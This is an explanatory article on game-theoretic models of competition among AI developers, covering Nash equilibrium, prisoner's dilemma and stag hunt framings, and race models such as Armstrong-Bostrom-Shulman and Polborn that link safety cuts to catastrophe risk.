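# Game-theoretic models of competition among AI developers: Nash equilibrium and ecosystem models

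## What the models contain and what a Nash equilibrium requires

Several companies compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, called frontier systems. A developer that gets ahead can expect customers, investment and influence. Making a system safe takes time and money, and a rival can spend the same amount of each on getting ahead instead. The best choice for one developer therefore depends on what the others do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices. Economists, political scientists and evolutionary game theorists have used it to study when competition leads AI developers to neglect safety.

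In many models of competition among AI developers, the developers are the only players, and the modeller looks for a Nash equilibrium: a set of choices, one per developer, such that no developer would gain by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. Other models are called ecosystem models. Some of these treat developers as a population in which successful strategies spread, and others add users, regulators or the press as players. The two kinds of model differ only partly in method, because modellers also solve many ecosystem models by finding a Nash equilibrium. The choice of players is separate from the method used to predict their behaviour.

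### Players, choices, payoffs and information

A game-theoretic model must specify the players, the choices available to each, what each player knows when it chooses, and each player's payoff, which is how much an outcome is worth to that player, counting everything it cares about. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) specifies all four.

The players are two developers. At every moment, each picks a speed between zero (a pause) and one (full speed), and its capability is the running total of its past speeds. Safety research advances in the background at a constant rate, slower than full speed. Until disaster strikes, developer *i* earns profit at the rate exp(α*A<sub>i</sub>* − β*A<sub>j</sub>*), where *A<sub>i</sub>* is its own capability, *A<sub>j</sub>* is its rival's, and α is larger than β. Its profit grows with its own progress, shrinks with its rival's, and grows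 if both advance together. When the leader's capability is ahead of safety research, there is a chance of a disaster that permanently ends both developers' profits. This makes the hazard shared, unlike a private risk, which falls only on the developer that took it. Each developer's payoff is its expected future profit, with later profit discounted. Both developers see both capabilities and the state of safety research, and can react immediately.

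Small changes to these assumptions affect how easily developers can sustain restraint. Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as lost profit, and they note that restraint would be easier to sustain if developers also cared about the harm to everyone else. Restraint becomes harder in a variant of their model where each developer's internal progress stays hidden from its rival for a fixed time.

A developer may lack information about the game itself, such as what a rival stands to gain, or about moves that others have already made. In game theory, whether choices are "simultaneous" depends on the second kind of information. Two developers that set their safety budgets three months apart still choose simultaneously if neither learns the other's figure before setting its own.

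### One table, and the same table with one payoff changed

In the simplest model, two developers, A and B, each choose once whether to do their safety work in full or cut it. The payoffs below come from the prisoner's dilemma in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), relabeled for AI developers. A's payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
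|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A cuts safety | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful too and 4 by cutting safety, so cutting is A's best reply, the choice with the highest payoff given what the other player does. If B cuts, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by cutting, so cutting is again the best reply. Cutting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it beats every alternative whatever the others do. B faces the same numbers, so both developers cut. This is the table's only Nash equilibrium, because in every other cell at least one developer would do better by switching alone. An equilibrium doesn't have to be good for anyone, and here each developer gets 1 when both could have had 3.

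Now suppose that customers desert a developer that cuts safety while its rival offers a careful product, so that a lone cutter gets 2 instead of 4. (If both cut, the customers have nowhere better to go, and the other payoffs stay as they were.)

| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A cuts safety | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each developer's best reply is now to match the other. Against a careful developer, being careful yields 3 and cutting yields 2, while against one that cuts, cutting still yields 1 and being careful yields 0. Neither strategy is dominant, and the table has two Nash equilibria, one with both developers careful and one with both cutting. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

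A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, then being careful is worth 3*p* to A and cutting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). These are equal at *p* = ½, which gives a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies (probabilities over choices instead of definite choices), where each developer is careful with probability one half. More generally, if a lone cutter gets *T*, being careful is better only when *p* exceeds 1/(4 − *T*). This threshold is two-thirds at *T* = 2.5 and 1 at *T* = 3. Above 3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

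When *T* = 2.5, both developers would still prefer the careful equilibrium, but cutting is risk-dominant, meaning that it does better against a rival equally likely to play either strategy. The payoffs alone therefore do not determine which equilibrium the players reach. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) reports simulations of a stag hunt whose mixed equilibrium lies at one half. Most pairs of simulated players converged on the stag, but some settled on the hare.

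Modellers disagree about which payoff table fits AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that casts AI risks as small games, counts 144 strategically distinct games, of which 12 are symmetric between the players. A single round of the race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is a Deadlock, a game easily mistaken for the prisoner's dilemma. A lone unsafe developer gets 2.4, two unsafe developers get 2 each, two safe ones get 1 each, and a lone safe one gets 0.6. Unsafe development dominates, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but the round contains no dilemma because two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones. The dilemma comes from a private risk that builds up over the whole race. Before accounting for that risk, a developer can expect 59 points if both always play safe and 68 if both always play unsafe. Mutual safety therefore gives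 the higher expected score once constant unsafe play carries more than about a 13.2 percent chance of losing everything.

### More than two developers

A payoff table for *n* developers needs *n* dimensions, so modellers usually write a formula instead. One way to extend the prisoner's dilemma is to let *x* be the share of a developer's rivals that are careful, with a payoff of 3*x* for being careful and 1 + 3*x* for cutting. Cutting gives 1 more whatever the rivals do, so everyone cuts. In the same extension of the stag hunt, the payoff is 3*x* for being careful and 1 + *x* for cutting, so being careful is the best reply when more than half of the rivals are careful. Everyone being careful and everyone cutting are therefore both equilibria.

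Averaging over rivals is a strong assumption, though. If one reckless developer can cause a disaster for all, being careful might have a payoff of 3 when every rival is careful and 0 otherwise, while cutting corners has a payoff of 2 when every rival is careful and 1 otherwise. A developer should then be careful only if it thinks there is a better than even chance that all its rivals will be. If the rivals decide independently and are equally likely to be careful, each must be careful with a probability above 50 percent when there are two developers, 84 percent when there are five, and 93 percent when there are ten. Everyone being careful is an equilibrium for any number of developers, but it becomes harder to expect as the number grows.

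### Why expect anyone to play an equilibrium?

The definition of a Nash equilibrium does not specify how players reach one. This hardly matters in the prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that knows its own payoffs and acts on them will cut safety whatever it expects its rival to do.

In the stag hunt, by contrast, rational choices may not produce an equilibrium. Suppose A is careful because it expects B to be careful, while B cuts because it expects A to cut. Each choice is sensible given the developer's beliefs, but the result (0 for A, 2 for B) is not an equilibrium. This can happen even if each developer is rational, believes the other is rational, believes the other believes this, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this common belief in rationality guarantees only that players avoid strictly dominated strategies, along with any that become strictly dominated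 once those are removed. The stag hunt has no such strategies, so common belief in rationality rules out neither choice. A and B do not reach an equilibrium because their beliefs about each other's choices are wrong.

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out how much players must know. They start from an easy case. If every player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, the choices form a Nash equilibrium, since everyone is replying to the truth. Usually, however, a player has only a conjecture, a probability distribution over what the others will do. The main results concern conjectures, and they turn on the difference between two grades of knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge if every player knows it. It is common knowledge if every player also knows that every player knows it, and so on without end. (To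 know something, in the paper's sense, is to give it probability one.)

For two players, mutual knowledge is enough. If developers A and B both know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. B knows A's payoffs, A's conjecture about B, and that A is rational, so B can think a choice by A possible only if it is a best reply to that conjecture. The same reasoning applies to A's conjecture about B. Each conjecture therefore contains only best replies to the other, as an equilibrium requires.

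The equilibrium here is in the developers' beliefs, so their choices can still fail to coordinate. If A and B each give the other a one-half chance of being careful in the stag hunt, both are indifferent, and A may be careful while B cuts corners. This also makes sense of mixed strategies, because the probabilities describe rivals' uncertainty about what a developer will do, and the developer doesn't have to choose at random.

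With three or more players, the requirements are much stronger. Payoffs and rationality must still be mutual knowledge, but the conjectures must now be common knowledge, and the players must have a common prior, meaning that any difference between their probabilities must come from different information. Under these conditions, everyone else holds the same conjecture about each player, and those conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

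Part of the reason is that B and C may disagree about A, and then there is no single expectation about A to put into an equilibrium. But Aumann and Brandenburger show that the weaker conditions are not enough even when the players agree. One of their examples can be adapted to AI. Two leading developers each launch a product in spring or autumn. One of them earns 1 if the launches coincide, and the other earns 1 if they do not. In the only equilibrium, each picks a season with even odds, independently of the other. A third developer can make a bet that pays 3 if the launches coincide and nothing otherwise, or take 2 for certain. In equilibrium the bet is worth 1.5, so the third developer declines it. Suppose, however, that its information leads it to think the launches will coincide three times in four, though it still gives each leader even odds on each season. The bet is now worth 2.25,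 so it bets. In this example the players have a common prior, their rationality is common knowledge, all three conjectures are mutual knowledge, and the players agree about each developer taken singly. Only common knowledge of the conjectures is missing, and the result is not a Nash equilibrium.

Beliefs about how rivals' choices are correlated are not unusual in a race. In the ten-developer stag hunt, one developer that cuts corners spoils the outcome for all. Suppose two developers each give every rival a 60 percent chance of being careful. One treats its nine rivals' choices as independent, so it puts the chance that all nine are careful at about 1 percent and cuts corners. The other expects its nine rivals to follow a common lead, so it puts that chance at 60 percent and is careful.

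To illustrate how players could come to know one another's conjectures, Aumann and Brandenburger describe a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has on customers' bargaining, and so knows what he expects of her, though they say they do not want to make too much of the example. AI developers are few and their situation is new, so they have nothing like the salesman's statistics. Public statements help somewhat. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing frontier development so that safety work could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Such statements come close to making what was said common knowledge, but not what each developer expects the others to do next.

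According to *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023), later work by Barelli, by Hellman, and by Bach and Tsakas has shown that somewhat weaker assumptions about common knowledge are enough for a Nash equilibrium. In *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, Ismail (2022) asks whether players could arrive at a common prior by themselves, and proves that in some games the assumption that all players know one another to be rational contradicts the assumption that they all know their beliefs will prove correct. The two assumptions are consistent in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

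Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions are sufficient for equilibrium but not necessary, so developers may reach one without meeting them. Players can arrive at an equilibrium by chance while knowing very little. A shared history or convention can also align their expectations, and Nash sketched an interpretation in which a large population settles into equilibrium through experience. Still, a modeller who finds a stag hunt among ten developers and reports the careful equilibrium should explain how the developers came to hold matching beliefs. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026), which concerns the users of AI, goes further and calls Nash equilibria ad hoc solutions with no bearing on real situations. That claim is too strong for games with a dominant strategy, where the prediction requires players to know almost nothing, but it is more persuasive for games with several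 equilibria.

### Equilibrium in a race that unfolds over time

When developers move more than once, a strategy is a plan for every situation that might arise, and Nash equilibrium allows plans that rest on empty threats. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of plans that remain best replies to one another from every point the race could reach, including points the plans would never lead to. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the plans depend only on the current state. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, that state consists of the two capabilities and the progress of safety research. A plan to pause until the rival first races, and then to race forever, can be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but it can be part of a Markov perfect one only if the current state still shows that the rival raced.

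Subgame perfection in effect assumes that a developer will trust its rival to be rational from then on, even after seeing the rival make a move that no rational player would make. Game theorists have argued for decades over whether the developer should.

### Two meanings of "ecosystem model"

The term "ecosystem model" has no settled definition. In one use, the ecosystem is an adapting population of many developers, in which strategies become more common when they earn more than others, without anyone computing a best reply. These are called evolutionary models. In the other use, the ecosystem includes actors besides developers who make their own choices. The two uses often appear together. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) describes a "regulatory ecosystem" of users who trust or distrust an AI system, developers who comply with the rules or do not, and regulators who enforce them or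 do not. Each actor represents the average behaviour of a population. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds a commentariat, which decides whether to pay the cost of checking developers' claims. The paper uses an evolution equation to track how the mix of strategies changes over time.

Evolutionary models and ecosystem models are not always the same. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) recommend population dynamics for studying an ecosystem of firms, users and institutions, and criticise existing race models for leaving out users and the social setting. Some of those race models are evolutionary, including a 2020 analysis of an idealised AI race by Han, Pereira and others. In *The Wealth of Agents*, Hanjie, Jimenez and colleagues (2026) compare AI agents that work alone with systems that combine agents from many developers.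 Their ecosystem consists of developers with different resources and skills, and their theoretical models examine when such developers have reason to specialise.

| Who the players are | Players best-reply to one another (equilibrium) | Strategies spread when they earn more (population) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers only | Fudenberg and Koh | The 2020 race by Han, Pereira and others |
| Developers and other actors | For example, a regulator sets how often it inspects and developers decide whether to comply | *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*; *Media and responsible AI governance* |

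The stag hunt shows that the choice of method depends little on which actors are being modelled. In a population version, many developers meet in random pairs and copy whichever strategy earns more. If a share *x* of them are careful, careful developers earn 3*x* on average and the others earn 1 + *x*, so care spreads if more than half are careful to begin with and dies out if fewer are. This threshold equals the probability in the mixed equilibrium, but here it is a share of the population rather than a developer's belief about its rival. The population model requires no assumptions about what developers know about one another, and the starting share determines which of the two equilibria the population reaches. However, the modeller has to defend the assumption that developers copy success.

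A model might add users and regulators and also switch from equilibrium analysis to population dynamics. If it predicts safer development than a developer-only equilibrium model, readers cannot tell from comparing the two whether the new actors or the new method made the difference.

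## One-shot races: when cutting safety is each developer's best reply

In a one-shot model, each developer chooses once how careful to be, without seeing the others' choices. A developer that slows down for safety lowers its chance of winning. If a less careful rival wins, the danger remains and the careful developer has also lost the prize. Each developer therefore has a reason to cut safety further than it would if it were alone.

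The best reason to take one-shot models seriously, even though the race lasts years, is probably that the first very powerful AI might end it. A developer can punish a rival for cutting safety only if there is a later round in which to do it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, quotes a post in which Hunter Ash contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and it can retaliate if attacked. In Ash's view, building a powerful enough AI and using it are the same act, so a country that held back could not retaliate. The essay rejects his conclusion.

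### A race in which only the winner's safety matters

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the argument into a model that many later papers build on. Each of *n* developers has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The developer with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk, because the other developers never build anything.

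The size of µ determines how much a developer can gain by cutting safety. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a developer's score. That is usually less than the gap between two developers' capabilities when µ is 5, but when µ is 0.5, it is enough for even the weakest developer to overtake a fully careful rival.

A developer gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Enmity, *e*, is how much a developer minds a rival winning. At *e* = 0 the developer does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity need not involve hatred, since a winner-take-all market has the same effect.

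Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second developer by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second developer can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability just under *s* − Δ, so winning this way is worth just under *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second developer therefore stays back as long as

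(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is above 1.

For example, if the leader's capability is 0.8, the second developer's is 0.5, and enmity is 0.6, the lead is 0.3. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. The second developer could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but it wouldn't gain by this, because losing is already worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to it. If the leader tried a level of 0.6, the second developer could win at just under 0.3, which is more than the 0.24 it would get by losing. The leader's safety falls to 0.3 if enmity is 1, and the leader can be completely safe if enmity is 0.3 or less.

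Δ/*e* is only the safest of several equilibria. The second developer will lose anyway, so it is no worse off setting its own safety level at zero, and in the example the leader would then have to drop to 0.3 to stay ahead. But the second developer would regret choosing zero if the leader turned out to be more careful than expected, because the second developer would then win the race and be certain to cause a disaster. This is a good reason to set the riskier equilibria aside.

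Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real developers could reach the equilibrium by each cutting safety a little in response to the others' cuts, until none gains by cutting further. This is plausible, but it involves a series of choices, whereas each developer in their model chooses only once.

### Ignorance, crowds and enmity

If developers know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level *s*. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a developer's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of an equally careful rival is worth *se*. But the developer has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to its risk of disaster. The expected gain and loss are equal at *s* = µ/(*en*), and developers choose complete safety if µ is at least *en*. Armstrong and colleagues thought this assumption about capability was close to the state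 of AI research when they wrote, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead there.

If each developer knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a limit of 1. Weaker developers take larger risks, and the most capable developer always wins.

The table gives the chance of disaster averaged over all possible capabilities, worked out from the paper's formulas with enmity at 0.6.

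| What developers know | µ = 1, two developers | µ = 1, five developers | µ = 5, two developers | µ = 5, five developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 17% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 58% | 75% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Everyone's | 48% | 72% | 12% | 26% |

The race is always safest when developers know no one's capability, including their own. Which of the other two conditions is safer depends on how much capability matters. When it matters a lot (large µ), the race is safer if each developer knows only its own capability than if all capabilities are public. A developer that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak developer rarely wins, since all the others must be weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever a single rival is close behind, which happens much more often. Five developers are safer than two in only one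 case in the table. In that case only weak developers take risks, and a weak developer is less likely to win in a larger field.

Armstrong and colleagues call the effect of information a hazard, but their result concerns only knowledge of capabilities. Developers in the model cannot inspect one another's safety work before choosing, so the result is not an argument for keeping that work secret.

Lower enmity always makes the race safer or leaves it as safe as before. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies one way to reduce it, a pledge by developers to give away a share of any extremely large profits from AI. Suppose the two developers in the worked example each pledge half the prize, and both value a donated dollar at 60 percent of a dollar they keep. The loser now cares less about losing, and effective enmity falls from 0.6 to 0.375. The leader's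 safety rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Although the leader gives half the prize away, its payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.64 because the prize is much more likely to exist. The second developer's payoff doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

The pledge to donate winnings works only if developers sign it and the winner honors it. Bova and colleagues propose that it take effect only if every developer signs, so that none is tempted to stay out and leave the giving to others. They are less confident that the winner would comply, because it might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

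### A race in which the least careful developer sets the risk

Armstrong's model assumes that safety depends only on how careful the winner is. That assumption fails if several developers build powerful systems and any of those systems could cause the disaster. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models this case.

Each of *N* players chooses a level *x*, where a higher *x* means fewer restrictions on its technology. Somewhere there is a critical level that triggers a catastrophe, but nobody knows where. *F*(*x*) is the probability that *x* is high enough to trigger it, so the chance of catastrophe depends only on the highest level that any player chooses. If it happens, everyone gets −1. If it doesn't, the players compete, and player *i* wins with probability

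*x<sub>i</sub>*<sup>α</sup> / (*x*<sub>1</sub><sup>α</sup> + … + *x<sub>N</sub>*<sup>α</sup>).

This is a contest function, a formula that turns the players' strengths into chances of winning. When α is close to 0, strength hardly affects who wins, and when α is very large, the strongest player almost certainly wins. The winner gets a prize worth π*<sub>i</sub>*, which can differ between players, and the losers get 0.

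The parameter π measures a player's willingness to risk catastrophe for victory. Polborn illustrates it with Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who heard that a bomb might ignite the oceans and wrote that it would be better to live as a slave of the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind. Taken literally, that statement implies a π of zero. On reflection, Compton accepted a risk of up to about three in a million.

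In any pure equilibrium (one without randomised choices), all players choose the same level of restriction. A player with tighter restrictions than the loosest player can raise its chance of winning by loosening them slightly, and this adds no risk because the loosest player's level determines the risk. It therefore keeps loosening until it matches the loosest player. This holds even if the players value the prize very differently.

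Everyone choosing the loosest possible level is therefore always an equilibrium, because a player that tightened its restrictions alone would fall behind without making anyone safer. A stricter common level is also an equilibrium if no player wants to deviate from it. The player with the highest π is the most tempted to deviate, so only that player's preference determines whether the stricter level holds, however cautious the others are.

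For the most reckless player not to gain from a small loosening, it must be the case that

α × (*N* − 1)/*N*² × π/(1 + π/*N*) ≤ ε,

where ε is now the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when restrictions loosen by 1 percent. In Polborn's numerical example, risk rises in proportion to *x*, and π is 0.1, so that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. With two players and α = 3, the safest equilibrium carries a 6.7 percent chance of catastrophe. At α = 30 the figure is 42 percent. A single developer would take no avoidable risk at all, because it would win anyway. And if α is high enough, the loosest level is the only equilibrium, however little the players care about winning.

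Polborn also finds that risk is highest with two players as long as π is at most 1, because a small loosening adds less to a player's chance of winning when there are more players. Armstrong and colleagues usually find the reverse. However, the inequality accounts only for small loosenings. With five players and α = 30, it yields a risk of 32 percent, but at that point a player would gain by loosening its restrictions by another 5 percent. The safest level at which no player gains from a deviation of any size carries a risk of about 38 percent. Two players are still the worst case in this example, but by a smaller margin than the inequality implies.

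### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Polborn's model always has a reckless equilibrium but only sometimes a restrained one. Writers who model the race as a game with two choices disagree about whether a restrained equilibrium exists. Some treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which recklessness is the only equilibrium, and others as a stag hunt, in which restraint is an equilibrium too.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives the clearest version of the first view. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks.) The players are two countries, but the arithmetic is the same for two developers. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. The player that builds AGI first gets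 *A*, and the other gets *B*. Two players at the same pace have equal chances of being first. A player that keeps the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, the added danger reduces both players' payoffs by *c*.

A player that accelerates against a baseline rival therefore raises its expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but loses *c*. If the rival is already accelerating, the gain is the same and there is no further loss, since both players lose *c* anyway. Here are one player's payoffs when *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, which makes the gain 2.

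| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, *c* = 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Accelerate, *c* = 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Baseline, *c* = 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Accelerate, *c* = 3 | 5 | 3 |

With a cost of 1, accelerating is better in both columns, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 3, accelerating is better only if the rival also accelerates, so the game is a stag hunt. The dispute therefore depends on the left-hand column, which shows whether a developer with a careful rival does better by racing or by being careful too. Holding back against a racing rival is the worse choice in both games, so the harm from doing that, which advocates of racing usually stress, does not settle the dispute.

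Despite their report's title, Abraham and colleagues say explicitly that their model allows both games. They do not estimate the gain or the cost. They establish a condition under which the race would be a prisoner's dilemma, and their opponents could accept the whole argument.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the prisoner's dilemma more directly. Each side's payoff is its own capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. Safety work slows capability, so anyone who does more of it than necessary loses. But this payoff has no term for a disaster, which makes the prisoner's dilemma close to an assumption. The paper defends the omission on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a prospective one. That may well describe how some leaders think, but it is a claim about their priorities and needs evidence from outside the model.

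### Do the stag hunt arguments work?

In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) conclude that AI competition is a stag hunt from the type of good at stake. In a race, they argue, the players compete for something that only one can enjoy and that neither can keep from the other. AI models differ on both counts. A developer can withhold them, as OpenAI could from Chinese users, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others, as with the Chinese company DeepSeek's open models, which anyone can run. Some economists, they write, call a situation with such goods a stag hunt.

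This doesn't work as an argument about payoffs. If being first brings most of the customers, two developers selling perfectly shareable software could each still prefer to cut safety while the other is careful. Babic and Wong compare a race to two drivers heading for a cliff, a game usually called chicken, in which the best reply to a rival that keeps going is to swerve. The model they need to refute is the prisoner's dilemma, in which the best reply is to keep going too. They do list real gains from cooperation, such as mutually beneficial trade and avoiding accidental escalation. Those gains raise the payoff from mutual cooperation, but Babic and Wong never compare that payoff with what one side could get by defecting.

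(Chicken deserves more attention than it gets here. Abraham and colleagues consider it unrealistic for AGI, but their cost is the same whether one side accelerates or both do. If one accelerating player costs everyone 1 and two cost everyone 4, then with the other numbers above it pays to accelerate against a careful rival and to hold back against a reckless one. That is chicken.)

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* compares building superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, alone with neither side building it, a comparison that Babic and Wong leave out. If neither side builds it, both get 0. If only one side does, it is certain to win unless it loses control of its AI, which happens with probability *q* and ruins everyone. Winning is worth 1, losing to a rival is worth −1, and doom is worth −*d*. Building alone therefore has an expected payoff of (1 − *q*) − *qd*, which is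 negative when *q* exceeds 1/(1 + *d*). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of doom passes 10 percent. Ash had claimed that deterrence fails unless the chance is well above 50 percent, but that would require doom to be no worse than winning is good.

The essay correctly points out that the threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose, which is a good reply to anyone who infers a prisoner's dilemma from how terrible defeat would be. But the threshold only tells us whether mutual restraint is an equilibrium, and players who are unsure of each other need more than that to choose restraint. In the essay's model, pausing is the better choice only if the other side will pause with a probability above (1 − *q*)/(*qd*). With *d* = 9 and a 15 percent chance of doom, the game is a stag hunt, yet each side must be at least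 63 percent confident that the other will pause. Racing remains the risk-dominant choice until the chance of doom reaches about 18 percent. The confidence needed also depends on how bad it is to lose. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the confidence needed at a 15 percent chance of doom rises from 63 to 77 percent.

The value of *d* is also open to dispute. A reader of the essay commented that winning might be at least as good as doom is bad for someone who expects winning to shape the whole future or save them from dying of old age. In that case, the threshold is 50 percent or higher.

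*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the costs of racing grow with the prize. The usual reason for a state to race is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But a developer could not survive losing control of a technology able to defeat a superpower's armed forces, and a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack before the project was complete. This is the strongest argument for a stag hunt, because it accepts its opponents' premise that the prize is very large. However, it does not show whether the costs exceed the prize. It also fits states better than companies, which do not have to fear military attack by their rivals.

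Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise object to a payoff table in which racing dominates. They argue that the benefits of winning may be overestimated and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If the first point is right, the table's payoffs for racing are too high. The second doesn't apply to a one-shot game, because opponents choose before they can react.

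### How much worse than losing must a disaster be?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, quantify the boundary between the games. In their model, two states each choose either to pause, which removes all risk, or to race, which carries a 15 percent chance of disaster if that state wins. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth −*C*. Suppose the loser gets nothing, the states are evenly matched, and racing against a pausing rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 percent. Under their formulas, racing is then the dominant strategy when *C* is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the game is a stag hunt, and above 8.9 pausing is better whatever the other state does.

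An uneven match can produce a fourth outcome, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose that one state would win 90 percent of the time if both were equally careful, and that *C* is 2. The leader should pause whatever the laggard does, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard should still race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent.

Best replies depend only on the relative gaps between payoffs, so Roussel and colleagues' payoffs in the winner-takes-all case are equivalent to Armstrong's with an enmity of 1/(1 + *C*). Making disaster worse therefore has the same effect in these models as making defeat less bad, although Roussel and colleagues present the option of making disaster worse than any gain from winning as a departure from Armstrong's model. The stag hunt begins when enmity falls below about 0.39, and pausing becomes dominant at about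 0.10. The new outcomes come from making the choice all-or-nothing and giving the weaker side some chance of winning.

When two states "pause" in Roussel and colleagues' model, they still compete and one of them still wins, so the pause is really a race at full safety. The baseline pace in the RAND model is similar. But in the essay, a pause means that nobody builds anything. If AI would make the world richer overall, such a halt gives up a gain that a safe race keeps, so a moratorium is harder to sustain than Roussel and colleagues' thresholds imply.

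Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes as evidence that states are moving toward restraint. The essay cites AI company leaders, including Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who have put the chance of doom at 10 percent or more. This evidence indicates that people take the danger seriously, but it doesn't measure how bad decision-makers think a disaster would be relative to how good winning would be. Without that ratio, nobody can tell which side of the threshold the decision-makers are on.

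The developers may also be on different sides of the threshold. Suppose that in the essay's model doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and that one developer puts the chance of doom at 20 percent while its rival, more confident in its own engineers, puts it at 5 percent. The confident developer will race whatever it expects the other to do. The worried one knows this and does better by racing too, so the less cautious developer determines what both do, as in Polborn's model.

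## Whether more developers make the race riskier

In Armstrong's model, having more developers usually makes disaster more likely, whereas Polborn finds that the danger is greatest with two. If crowded races are riskier, regulators have a reason to allow mergers between AI companies that they would otherwise block. Two models from 2026 support the view that crowding adds risk. Their results depend on whether a newcomer has its own chips and researchers, and whether its systems are a new source of danger.

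### One budget for speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study developers that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises a developer's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. When more developers share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, which leaves less for safety across the industry. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster when it does.

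A small example with invented numbers, not taken from the paper, has the same features. Two developers would each need four years on average to reach AGI if they spent all their resources on speed, and eight if they spent half. The chance that the first AGI causes a disaster equals the fraction of resources its builder spent on speed. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −1 to everyone. Developers discount the future at 5 percent a year.

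In equilibrium, the two developers each spend 22 percent of their resources on speed, so the risk of disaster is 22 percent. A single developer with the same total resources would spend 14 percent, while five developers sharing them would spend 27 percent each and ten would spend 29 percent. A single developer gains from speed only by getting the prize sooner. A developer with rivals also gains by taking the prize from them, and its own safety work matters less because another developer will probably build the first AGI.

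### Why developers join a race with a negative expected payoff

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that once the number of developers exceeds a critical value, developers race even though their expected payoff from achieving AGI is negative. The expected payoff is positive when there are fewer developers than that.

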